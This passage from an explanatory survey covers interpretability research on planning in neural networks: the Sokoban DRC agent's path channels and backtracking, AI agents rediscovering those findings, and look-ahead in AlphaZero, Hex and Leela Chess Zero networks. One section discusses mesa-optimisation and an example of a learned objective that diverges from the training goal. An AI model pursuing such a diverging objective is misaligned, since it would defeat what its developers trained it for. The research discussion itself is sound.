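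In further experiments, leaving out the "never" vectors on the short route lowered success rates, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. It seems that the network chooses the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", whereas a direction at the start of a box's route has more influence on the rest of that route.

Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better. They used 200 levels that the agent failed without thinking time, each with a corridor that a hasty push would block. Adding a vector for the agent's step into the corridor, or for a sideways push of the box at its entrance, let the agent solve some of these levels. In the second layer, the agent vector worked very well, but the box vector did no better than random ones. In the third layer, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network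 detects conflicts between planned steps in or just after the second layer, and revises the boxes' routes in the third.

These levels were all built for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on standard hard levels, at many different moments, and found that simply adding a probe vector was not enough there. They instead made the smallest change to the activations *h* that raised the probe's reading to a chosen value α:

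$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

where *p* is the probe's weight vector. If *h* = (1, 2), *p* = (2, 0) and α = 6, the current reading is 2. The formula adds (2, 0), which gives (3, 2) and a reading of exactly 6. They also set the readings for the other labels to zero.

Changing a box's direction in this way changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures involved a direction that would have got the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The same method applied to the agent's own direction worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when any alternative counted.

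The low figures for the agent's direction don't necessarily contradict the 98.8% from the hand-made levels, because the tests were quite different. Bush and colleagues offered the agent a second good path and blocked the first along its whole length, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square and left the rest of the network's plan pointing the other way. Taufeeque and colleagues' result supports the idea that the network plans the boxes' routes first and derives the agent's path from them. They also found that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

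### When the plans appear, and in which networks

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps of the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. The two concepts mostly emerged during this early period. Copies with higher probe scores gained more from thinking time, measured as the number of extra medium-difficulty levels a copy solved after a five-step pause. The copies that gained more also improved their decoded plans more during the pause.

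This is what one would expect if the agent uses the plans to benefit from extra time. But many things improve together early in training, so they will be correlated even if none causes another. The interventions are stronger evidence. In Taufeeque and colleagues' training run, the benefit of thinking time appeared within 70 million steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve more of those without extra time.

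A grid-shaped memory and several rounds per move both suit this kind of planning, so Bush and colleagues examined other designs. One network had a single layer that ran nine times per move, and another had nine layers that each ran once. After 100 million steps, the single-layer network solved 84.9% of new levels and the nine-layer network solved 94.2%. Both networks represented the two concepts, and interventions worked on both. In the nine-layer network, the box routes could be read from layers six to eight, but changing them had the most effect in layer six. The later layers seem to hold a copy of a decision the network has already made.

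The researchers also trained a ResNet, an image-processing network with no memory from one move to the next. It runs through its 24 blocks of layers once per move. The box routes became clearer up to about the tenth block and the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, so this network also seems to plan the box routes before the agent's path. In two of four published examples, it had a successful plan by the tenth block. Interventions worked best in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks.

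Results from Mini PacMan, a game in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase, are less clear. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on it and found little evidence of the agent approach direction concept, but probes could decode which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led towards a nearby goal, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible, and changed more than in Sokoban. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they did not test whether changing the paths changes the agent's behaviour. They also tried several versions of the concept before finding one that worked, which makes its success less convincing than if they had chosen it in advance.

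### Could AI agents find the same plans?

Bush and colleagues knew what kind of plan they were looking for. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find it without being told what to look for. Chung had also worked on the original study. The agents received the game and the trained network, and were asked whether such a network forms plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. They did not have internet access or the original findings.

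The agents worked in Station, a system that imitates a small research community. Six agents, running on three language models, chose their own questions, ran experiments and wrote papers for one another to read. A supervisor agent kept the others on a chosen research direction for at least 60 turns, and the agents received regular prompts to judge their work as an outside expert would. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original paper's findings into 11 items: four about probing, four about how plans form and three about interventions. An item counted only if the final report stated it with supporting evidence.

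Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 items (75.8%) over three runs. Without the supervisor and the prompts for reflection, it recovered 57.9%, with the largest drop in the intervention findings. Two other research systems, one tested with three different models, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Another AI model graded the reports. An author of the original paper, who did not know which system had written each report, agreed with 64 of the model's 66 judgments.

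The original paper appeared in 2025, so the language models may have read it during training. However, the systems that did poorly used the same models, so memory alone is unlikely to explain Station's result. The records of those weaker systems suggest that they chose unsuitable concepts to probe early on, which left them with no useful representation to track over time or alter. An investigator who starts with the wrong concept can therefore easily miss the plans in DRC, but Station's agents were able to find them without being told which concepts the original paper probed.

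Station's agents did best on the probing findings, but they did not discover that plans grow both forward from boxes and backward from targets. This may be due to the agents' limits, or the pattern may be less obvious than the published examples suggest. The checklist scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because the agents earned credit only for agreeing with the original paper. One of that paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' ideas that went beyond the paper. Three quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concerned minor details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

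## The planning algorithm in the Sokoban network's weights

Probes can show that a DRC network contains a route for each box, but not how the network computes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the computation through the weights of the DRC they had trained for their 2024 study. In their account, the network draws routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, erases stretches that run into walls, and lets the remaining routes compete. A revised version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

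### Channels that mark a route

Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 numbers for every square. Each of those numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a grid called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. Several standard automated methods for finding structure in networks did not work well, so the researchers inspected every channel by hand and sorted them as follows.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square marks |
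|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which the player will push a box off the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the player will leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | two or more of these directions together |
| Next action | 8 | the player's next move |
| Entities | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*, which are harder to read than they look in the table. Some mark a route with negative numbers, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The researchers had to correct these shifts before the routes lined up with the corridors.

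The network has 20 box channels for four directions, and Taufeeque and colleagues found two uses for the extra ones. Information moves only one square each time a layer runs, so copies of a channel in different layers let a route grow by several squares per move. The network also stores near and distant moves separately. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover steps 10 to 50.

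Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and a second box has to cross it later going down. The long-term box-down channel marks the square well in advance, while the short-term box-right channel suppresses the short-term box-down channel there. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the downward mark appears in the short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' probes pooled information from all these channels, which made the plan look like a map of routes without an order. The separate channels show that the network stores some of the order.

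DRC carries its routes from one move to the next mostly through its layers' ordinary outputs, which feed into the next round, even though it has a memory cell designed to carry information over. The network solved 21.3% fewer levels when the researchers replaced the memory cell's contents with their average at the start of every move, and it solved none when they did the same to the outputs.

### How a route grows

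The network builds routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. For example, a kernel might add part of the left-hand neighbour's value to each square of the box-right channel. Each time the network applies this kernel, a route marked in that channel becomes one square longer.

The small level below shows how the kernels work together. The box starts at the top left and the target is at the bottom right. The player can stand above and to the left of the squares shown, and walls are below and to the right. The arrows mark the two shortest routes.

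| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| box: ↓ or → | → | → | ↓ |
| ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| → | → | → | target |

The encoder, which reads the board, starts short route segments. Its weights detect boxes, targets and the player from a few squares away. In this level, it would mark "down" and "right" at the box, "down" just above the target, and "right" just left of the target.

*Linear plan extension* kernels then lengthen each segment in a straight line, with one set working forwards from the box and another backwards from the target. Here, the downward segment from the box extends along the left side, and the segment from the target extends back along the bottom row until they meet in the corner. The other route forms the same way along the top and the right side.

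*Turn plan extension* kernels carry a route around corners, from the channel for one direction into the channel for another. These kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight ahead. Negative contributions at walls and targets stop segments from running past them.

Both routes now begin at the box, but the player can push the box in only one direction. The short-term channels settle this by suppressing one another at each square, a mechanism known as *winner-takes-all*. A simplified version, with *d* for the strength of "down" and *r* for the strength of "right", is

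$$d_{\text{new}} = 2d - r, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = 2r - d,$$

with both values kept between 0 and 1. If *d* starts at 0.52 and *r* at 0.50, the next pairs are (0.54, 0.48), (0.60, 0.42), (0.78, 0.24) and (1, 0). A tiny advantage has become a firm choice. The real weights are different, and they favour "down" slightly over "right", which breaks exact ties. Long-term channels are exempt from the competition, so a plan for later can survive while another direction wins now.

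Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible by the second round of computation. The box's square settled on "down" in the sixth, although the kernels kept extending routes until the eighth. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as the explanation predicts.

### How the network abandons a route

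If a wall fills the third square down on the left side of the small level, the downward route is a dead end. The network puts a negative value at the wall, and the same kernels that lengthen routes carry that value back along the failed one. "Down" weakens at the box and stops suppressing "right", so the network switches to the other route. In planning, this is called backtracking. Planning programs normally keep a record of their choices to do this, but the network uses the route itself as the record.

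The researchers traced an example on a 20×20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue upwards or turn. It continued upwards because the linear kernels are stronger, then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. A negative value spread back from there to the junction, where the other direction became active and led to the correct solution. When the researchers forced the values at the last wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

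Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the intervention on moments, drawn from 512 levels, when part of a route had lost more than half its strength after the value on a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values that serve other purposes, such as the competition between directions. That is plausible, but they did not filter those cases out, so the evidence for backtracking is much stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

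### From the route to the next move

The box's route determines much of the player's route. To push a box down, the player must stand directly above it. One kernel therefore copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then extend their paths with similar kernels. One group of channels picks out the direction marked at the player's current square, and another spreads that direction across the whole board, where the final layers read it.

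After each move, the encoder detects the new positions of the player and the boxes and cancels the part of the route they have just covered. The network therefore doesn't need to plan from scratch at every step.

These kernels have the effect of a partial *transition model*, the component of a planning program that gives the result of each action. They encode the fact that a push to the right leaves a box one square further right. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set a much stricter standard for agents with built-in world models. They call such a model faithful if

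$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)),$$

where *f* is the true effect of action *a* on state *s*, *r* translates the state into the network's activations, and *f̂* is the learned prediction. In words, predicting inside the network must give the same result as acting and then looking. The activations must also preserve the whole state. DRC's extension kernels are too limited to meet this standard, since they treat each box separately and produce a longer route, not a new board.

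### Does the network depend on these channels?

Labels assigned by looking at activations may be wrong, so the researchers tested them in several ways. In one test, they cleared the memory of a group of channels before each move by replacing the group's activations with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting from a blank memory. The channels could still carry out short calculations but could not build up a plan over several moves.

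The paper reports the damage as a percentage of the original solve rate, not in percentage points. The last column is calculated from that percentage and the unaltered network's 76.6% solve rate on medium-difficulty levels.

| Memory cleared | Relative fall in solve rate | Implied solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 76.6% |
| 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |
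| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% | 45% |

Clearing 59 channels would be expected to do more damage than clearing 37, so the last row compares equal numbers of channels. Clearing path channels still does about four times as much harm. Even with no memory in any path channel, the network solves about a third of the levels, so many medium levels evidently don't require a plan built up over several moves.

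A second test changed the activations to make the player take a different action. It used 10,000 moments of play and counted each as a success if the change worked for any alternative action, the more lenient of the 2024 study's two measures.

| What the researchers changed | Success by channel | Success by earlier probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
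| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% | – |
| Next action, spread across the board | 99.7% | – |

For boxes, the channels did only slightly better than the probes, and the margins of error overlap. They did much better for the player's own movement, and the difference would probably have been larger if the test had left out moments when the player was pushing a box, because the agent channels have no influence then. The high scores for the next-action channels are less informative about planning, since these channels sit just before the output and almost any change to them would change the move.

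The third test measured how well a channel's activations could be predicted from simple facts. For box-movement channels, predictions based only on the current positions of the player, boxes, targets and floor had an average correlation of 21% with the real activations. Adding the later moves of the player and boxes raised this to 66%. The correlation for unlabelled channels also rose, from 16% to 40%, so parts of the plan may be stored in channels that nobody has yet interpreted.

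### Stretching the algorithm to larger boards

If the account is right, it should explain some of the network's failures. The researchers trained the network only on 10×10 boards, including the surrounding wall, and its final layers accept no other size. For larger boards, they replace those layers with a 135-weight probe that reads the next action from the last remaining layer's activations. The probe agrees with the original layers 77.9% of the time. With the probe, the planning layers can solve the level with the 20×20 dead end, but they fail on 30×30 and 40×40 versions.

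The reason is visible in the path channels, where activations weaken as a route grows and fade out beyond ten to 15 squares. If each new square received 0.8 times the strength of the one before, the strength after ten squares would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Multiplying the kernel weights by 1.2 would raise the factor to 0.96 and the strength after ten squares to about 0.66. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise the factor to 1.12, and the signal would grow with every square.

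The network behaves much like this simplified version. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the planning layers solved the 40×40 level. In another type of level, with a corridor that zigzags across the board, the same change raised the largest solvable size from 15×15 to 25×25. When they used a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the route got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and at random.

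This prediction is impressive because the researchers diagnosed a specific fault and repaired it without retraining. It is weaker evidence for the extension kernels in particular, because the researchers scaled every kernel that passes activations between layers and rounds, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. Fading signals would be a problem for many algorithms that spread information across a grid, and stronger weights might help those too.

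### What the account leaves out

The algorithm described so far covers one box at a time, but a standard level has four. The network sometimes moves one box partway, switches to another, and then returns to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how or when it switches. They also saw the network choose a different plan after they moved the player by one square or slightly altered an obstacle, even when the change didn't affect which plan was better. The 21 unlabelled channels may be involved, since they appear to matter more on difficult levels.

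The 2025 paper examined one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other DRCs trained on Sokoban would learn the same algorithm, but they can't prove it. Their main reason is that different teams have independently trained networks with similar performance and similar gains from thinking time. This evidence is indirect because different algorithms can produce similar behaviour.

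The paper also covers only one architecture, whose kernels connect neighbouring squares. This suits Sokoban, where each push moves a box to a neighbouring square. A network without that layout would have to learn which squares are adjacent before it could extend a route, and might find a different algorithm. The network studied is small, with 1.28 million weights, compared with 124 million in the early language model GPT-2 small, according to the researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. Inspecting every channel by hand is feasible in a network this small but would take far longer in a large language model.

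### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues also make the broader claim that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that earn more reward. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

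The distinction matters because the two objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or red things, and its training reward would be the same in either case. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

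Behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimiser in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because a person designed it for that purpose. *Pacing outside the box*, an earlier post from the same research group, FAR AI, nonetheless presents DRC as a mesa-optimiser on behavioural evidence. It reports, for example, that 75% of the loops in an agent's first five steps disappeared when the agent received thinking time beforehand. One reader asked whether the network might be using the extra time to analyse the current board more thoroughly, without searching.

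The evidence from the weights answers much of that objection. The network represents possible routes, extends them according to the rules for pushing boxes, discards some, and chooses among others. The level with two equal routes shows that it can represent alternatives at the same time, at least when they are equally good. This is a modest form of search. The routes grow in parallel, and there is little sign that the network examines long lists of candidates as a chess program does.

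The evidence that the network explicitly represents an objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a route in the path channels acts as its value, because obstacles lower it and the network chooses the strongest route. To find out what this value measures, they built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. They then set the network's activations to represent all but the last two squares of each route. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter one.

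Route strength therefore doesn't measure length, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. In normal play, shorter routes tend to win because they connect first. Breadth-first search, which explores all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on, also finds shortest routes without comparing their lengths, so this isn't evidence against the network using search. But it suggests that the network has no general score for how good a plan is. Route strength depends partly on how the route grew, since straight stretches pass on more activation than turns.

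The network tends to connect boxes to targets, and a defender of the claim could call this a simpler objective, with route strength as the measure of progress. But much of the tendency is built into the kernels that start routes at targets and stop them at walls, and it is difficult to identify a separate objective that the search uses. The reward also depends on placing all four boxes, whereas the known path values concern one box's route at a time. The unlabelled channels could contain a score for the whole level, but nobody has found one.

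Even a network simpler than DRC can qualify as a learned optimizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an image network trained on solved mazes, without reinforcement learning. The network marks dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spreads both signals along the corridors until only the correct path remains positive. According to the paper, the network is "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but its range of possible goals is very limited. DRC does more, because it handles movable boxes and chooses between routes, but its known goals are similarly narrow.

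The researchers' descriptions of DRC vary. The 2025 paper claims to settle whether mesa-optimisers exist. The slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, also call DRC a concrete example of one, but say it has only "sort of a value function". The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* refers to a "planning-like algorithm" and part of a transition model, and does not mention a value function. These more cautious descriptions fit the evidence better, because DRC has learned to search for routes but there is little evidence that it pursues a goal of its own.

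Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. The one mismatch found in DRC, its indifference to route length, is minor. In the level with routes of 13 and seven squares, the longer route takes about six extra pushes, which lowers the score by 0.6 points, while solving a level earns 10. The researchers had to set the network's activations by hand to make it choose the longer route.

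## Human concepts and look-ahead in networks trained by self-play

The Sokoban agents received partial credit for each box they pushed onto a target. In Go and chess, researchers have trained programs that play against themselves and get no feedback from the game except who won. People have studied both games for centuries, so researchers can look for many named human ideas in what these programs learn.

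### What self-play teaches

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program started with random weights and used one network to play both sides. For any position, the network outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result. Before every move, a Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search that DeepCube used, runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second and usually better set of probabilities, π. When the game ends, *z* is 1 for every position in which the player to move went on to win and −1 for the others. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

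$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a penalty on large weights.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but the search visits A 400 times and B 1,200 times. Training then pushes A's probability towards 0.25 and B's towards 0.75. If the player wins the game, training also pushes *v* towards 1.

This process uses no human games, but the search supplies a target for every position, so the network doesn't have to learn good moves from wins and losses alone. In effect, the network is trained to predict, in a single forward pass, what a search would conclude after looking many moves ahead. A network that learned to look ahead internally would be better at this.

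### Corner sequences in Go

Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues tracked these through three days of training and 4.9 million games. They show when each of five human joseki first appeared in the self-play games. After 10 hours, the program favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often. It later switched to a variation that human players had not known.

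The first appearance of a human sequence is weak evidence, because a program that plays millions of games will play many short sequences by chance. How often it plays each sequence is more informative. The program came to play the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence and then replaced it, so the human sequence was a stage in its development.

The search may contribute as much to the sequences as the network does. In a longer training run, the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 playing alone and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

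DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, though the program learned it in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. This may be because a tree search has to follow a ladder move by move, whereas a person can see where it leads by extending the pattern. A strong program can evidently lack knowledge that people consider elementary. Players later beat other strong Go programs with unusual moves.

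Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The team suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different strategy from people's. However, researchers had to look inside the network to find out how much of a program's knowledge is human.

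### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. They defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number, such as one that returns 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if not. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with a handwritten formula. The formula scores material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety, mobility, threats and other features separately. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves.

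AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, with 16,384 activations after each. For every concept, block and saved copy of the network, the researchers trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They scored most of the numerical concepts by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat c)^2}{\sum (c - \bar c)^2},$$

where *c* is the true value, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Probes on the raw board, on the untrained network and on random labels served as baselines.

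For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. From then on, they rose with depth over roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off. Stockfish's overall evaluation was surprisingly easy to read from the network, with *r*² above 0.75 after ten blocks from step 64,000 onwards, according to the longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move didn't level off, but kept rising through the network. That concept depends on the opponent's possible replies, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead without any search.

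Probes could predict other concepts, such as Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance, from early blocks but much less well from later ones. The network may use this information in an early calculation and then discard it, or later blocks may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Concepts about pawns were disproportionately hard to predict from AlphaZero's activations. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The researchers penalised probes for using many activations, so AlphaZero may still represent concepts that the probes predicted poorly. For example, a network might mark a threatened queen in activations tied to the queen's square, and a probe limited to a few activations would then cover only the squares where queens are most often threatened. The penalty may affect pawn concepts most because there are more pawns than any other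 type of piece.

Some of the probes' errors reflect a difference between the human concept and the network's version that a chess programmer can understand. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave out a half-finished exchange because its search will play it out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to account for the capture.

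### The order in which concepts appeared

To relate these concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions from a handful of them, using

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b),$$

where *c* lists the concept values and the weights *w* show how much each contributes. With piece counts alone, the weights settled close to the values that chess books give, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Together with the probes and the program's choice of openings, these weights give a rough timetable.

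| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict the evaluation |
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of what it will know about material |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replace nearly random ones |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain much more weight |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the conventional ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the study's researchers, reached similar conclusions from the games alone, before seeing the other results. He compared copies of the program from different stages of training and found that the copy from step 16,000 misjudged material. The copy from step 32,000 evaluated material well but underestimated attacks on the king, and the copy from step 128,000 was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

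These weights still show only correlation. If AlphaZero used some other quantity that usually rises and falls with king safety, the table would look the same. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on concepts, partly because concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, an experimenter can't move the queen out of danger without putting the king in check.

AlphaZero's opening choices developed in the opposite direction to those in human chess. The researchers measured the spread of White's first moves in bits, where *b* bits correspond to 2ᵇ equally likely moves.

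| Player | Bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |

Early human players nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn, and later generations added alternatives. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them down. The comparison is uneven because the human records contain mostly games by skilled players, while AlphaZero's include games from early in training, when it played poorly. Training also adds random variation to AlphaZero's moves, which keeps its final choices more varied.

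Separate AlphaZero training runs learned similar concepts but preferred different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black can reply with a knight move (the Berlin defence) or a pawn move, and modern experts consider them equally good. Two of four runs gave the Berlin defence about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. A researcher who saw only one run might have concluded that AlphaZero had settled the old debate over which reply is better.

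### Representing a concept and playing by it in Hex

In Hex, two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Beginners learn a pattern called the bridge, in which two of a player's stones are separated by two empty cells that each touch both stones. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

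Lovering and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, trained AlphaZero on a 9×9 board. They used probes to test whether the network represented human concepts, and constructed positions to test whether the program played accordingly. A program could pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might represent a bridge but fail to complete it when attacked, or complete it only because its search finds that every other move loses.

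Lovering and colleagues found the second kind of gap during training, when the tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. This fits how self-play works, because the search produces better moves that the network then learns to predict. Concepts about short-term play near the end of a game were easiest to read in the final layers, and those about long-term play in the middle layers.

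### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its network without the program's search. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each word.

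This version of Leela learned by supervised training on the search results of an earlier Leela network, which had played against itself. Its knowledge still came from self-play rather than human games, and Jenner and colleagues note that the training objective is similar to AlphaZero's. But because this version did not learn from its own games, the experiments can't show that a network would learn look-ahead from its own wins and losses. The researchers also retrained it slightly so that it no longer needed to see earlier positions in the game.

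#### Choosing the puzzles

Many chess positions require no calculation, so Jenner and colleagues searched for some that do among 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning line. The solver plays the first and third moves, and the opponent plays the second. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

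In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the set. The second move lands on the same square as the first in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The results therefore concern forcing tactical positions, many with a sacrifice, and show little about ordinary play.

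#### Changing a future square

If Leela looks ahead to the rook move to h4 before it plays the knight move, its activations at h4 might contain information about that future move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose a change that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the small network's choices, so that only a player who calculated ahead would notice it. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's run on the original position.

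The researchers measured the damage in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct first move. In the layer where the contrast was clear, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. The most damaging of these lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. Because the researchers picked the most damaging of up to 61 squares in each puzzle, this gap is smaller than it would be for a typical square.

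They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. An *attention head* passes information between squares, using 4,096 numbers to control how much each square receives from every square. In one head, they set to zero only the number that controls the flow from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a far larger effect than setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero together. The link is clearly important in some positions, but Leela can do without it in most puzzles.

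A third experiment comes closest to testing whether Leela works out the consequences of moves. Some heads connect squares along the lines on which a particular piece moves, such as ranks and files for a rook. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its destination square, so that the network could not detect what a rook there would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

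#### Reading the move two turns ahead

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the first move. The probe uses a formula modelled on the attention head described above to compare activations at pairs of squares. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The puzzles make this prediction easier because each has one best line, which Leela already finds. The probe could not do as well in positions where the third move depends on an unpredictable reply.

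By Bush and colleagues' standard for planning in Sokoban, Leela represents a future move and that representation influences its choice. The evidence that it evaluates the move is weaker. A network that had memorised many tactical patterns, each with its key squares, might also store information at h4 and depend on it. The experiment with the rook heads counts against this explanation because it blocked only the effects of the future rook. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, and they don't fully explain its algorithm.

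### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Probes detected the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though better than chance, and Cruz places the limit of Leela's look-ahead near that move.

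Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and the results differed sharply between types. The head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the solver's next move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. Leela therefore looks ahead either through several mechanisms or through one that researchers understand only for some types of puzzle.

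On a separate set of 609 puzzles, Cruz tested whether the network considers alternative lines of play. Corrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it considers both and picks between them. This result partly fills the gap that Jenner and colleagues left.

### Correct moves that the network discards

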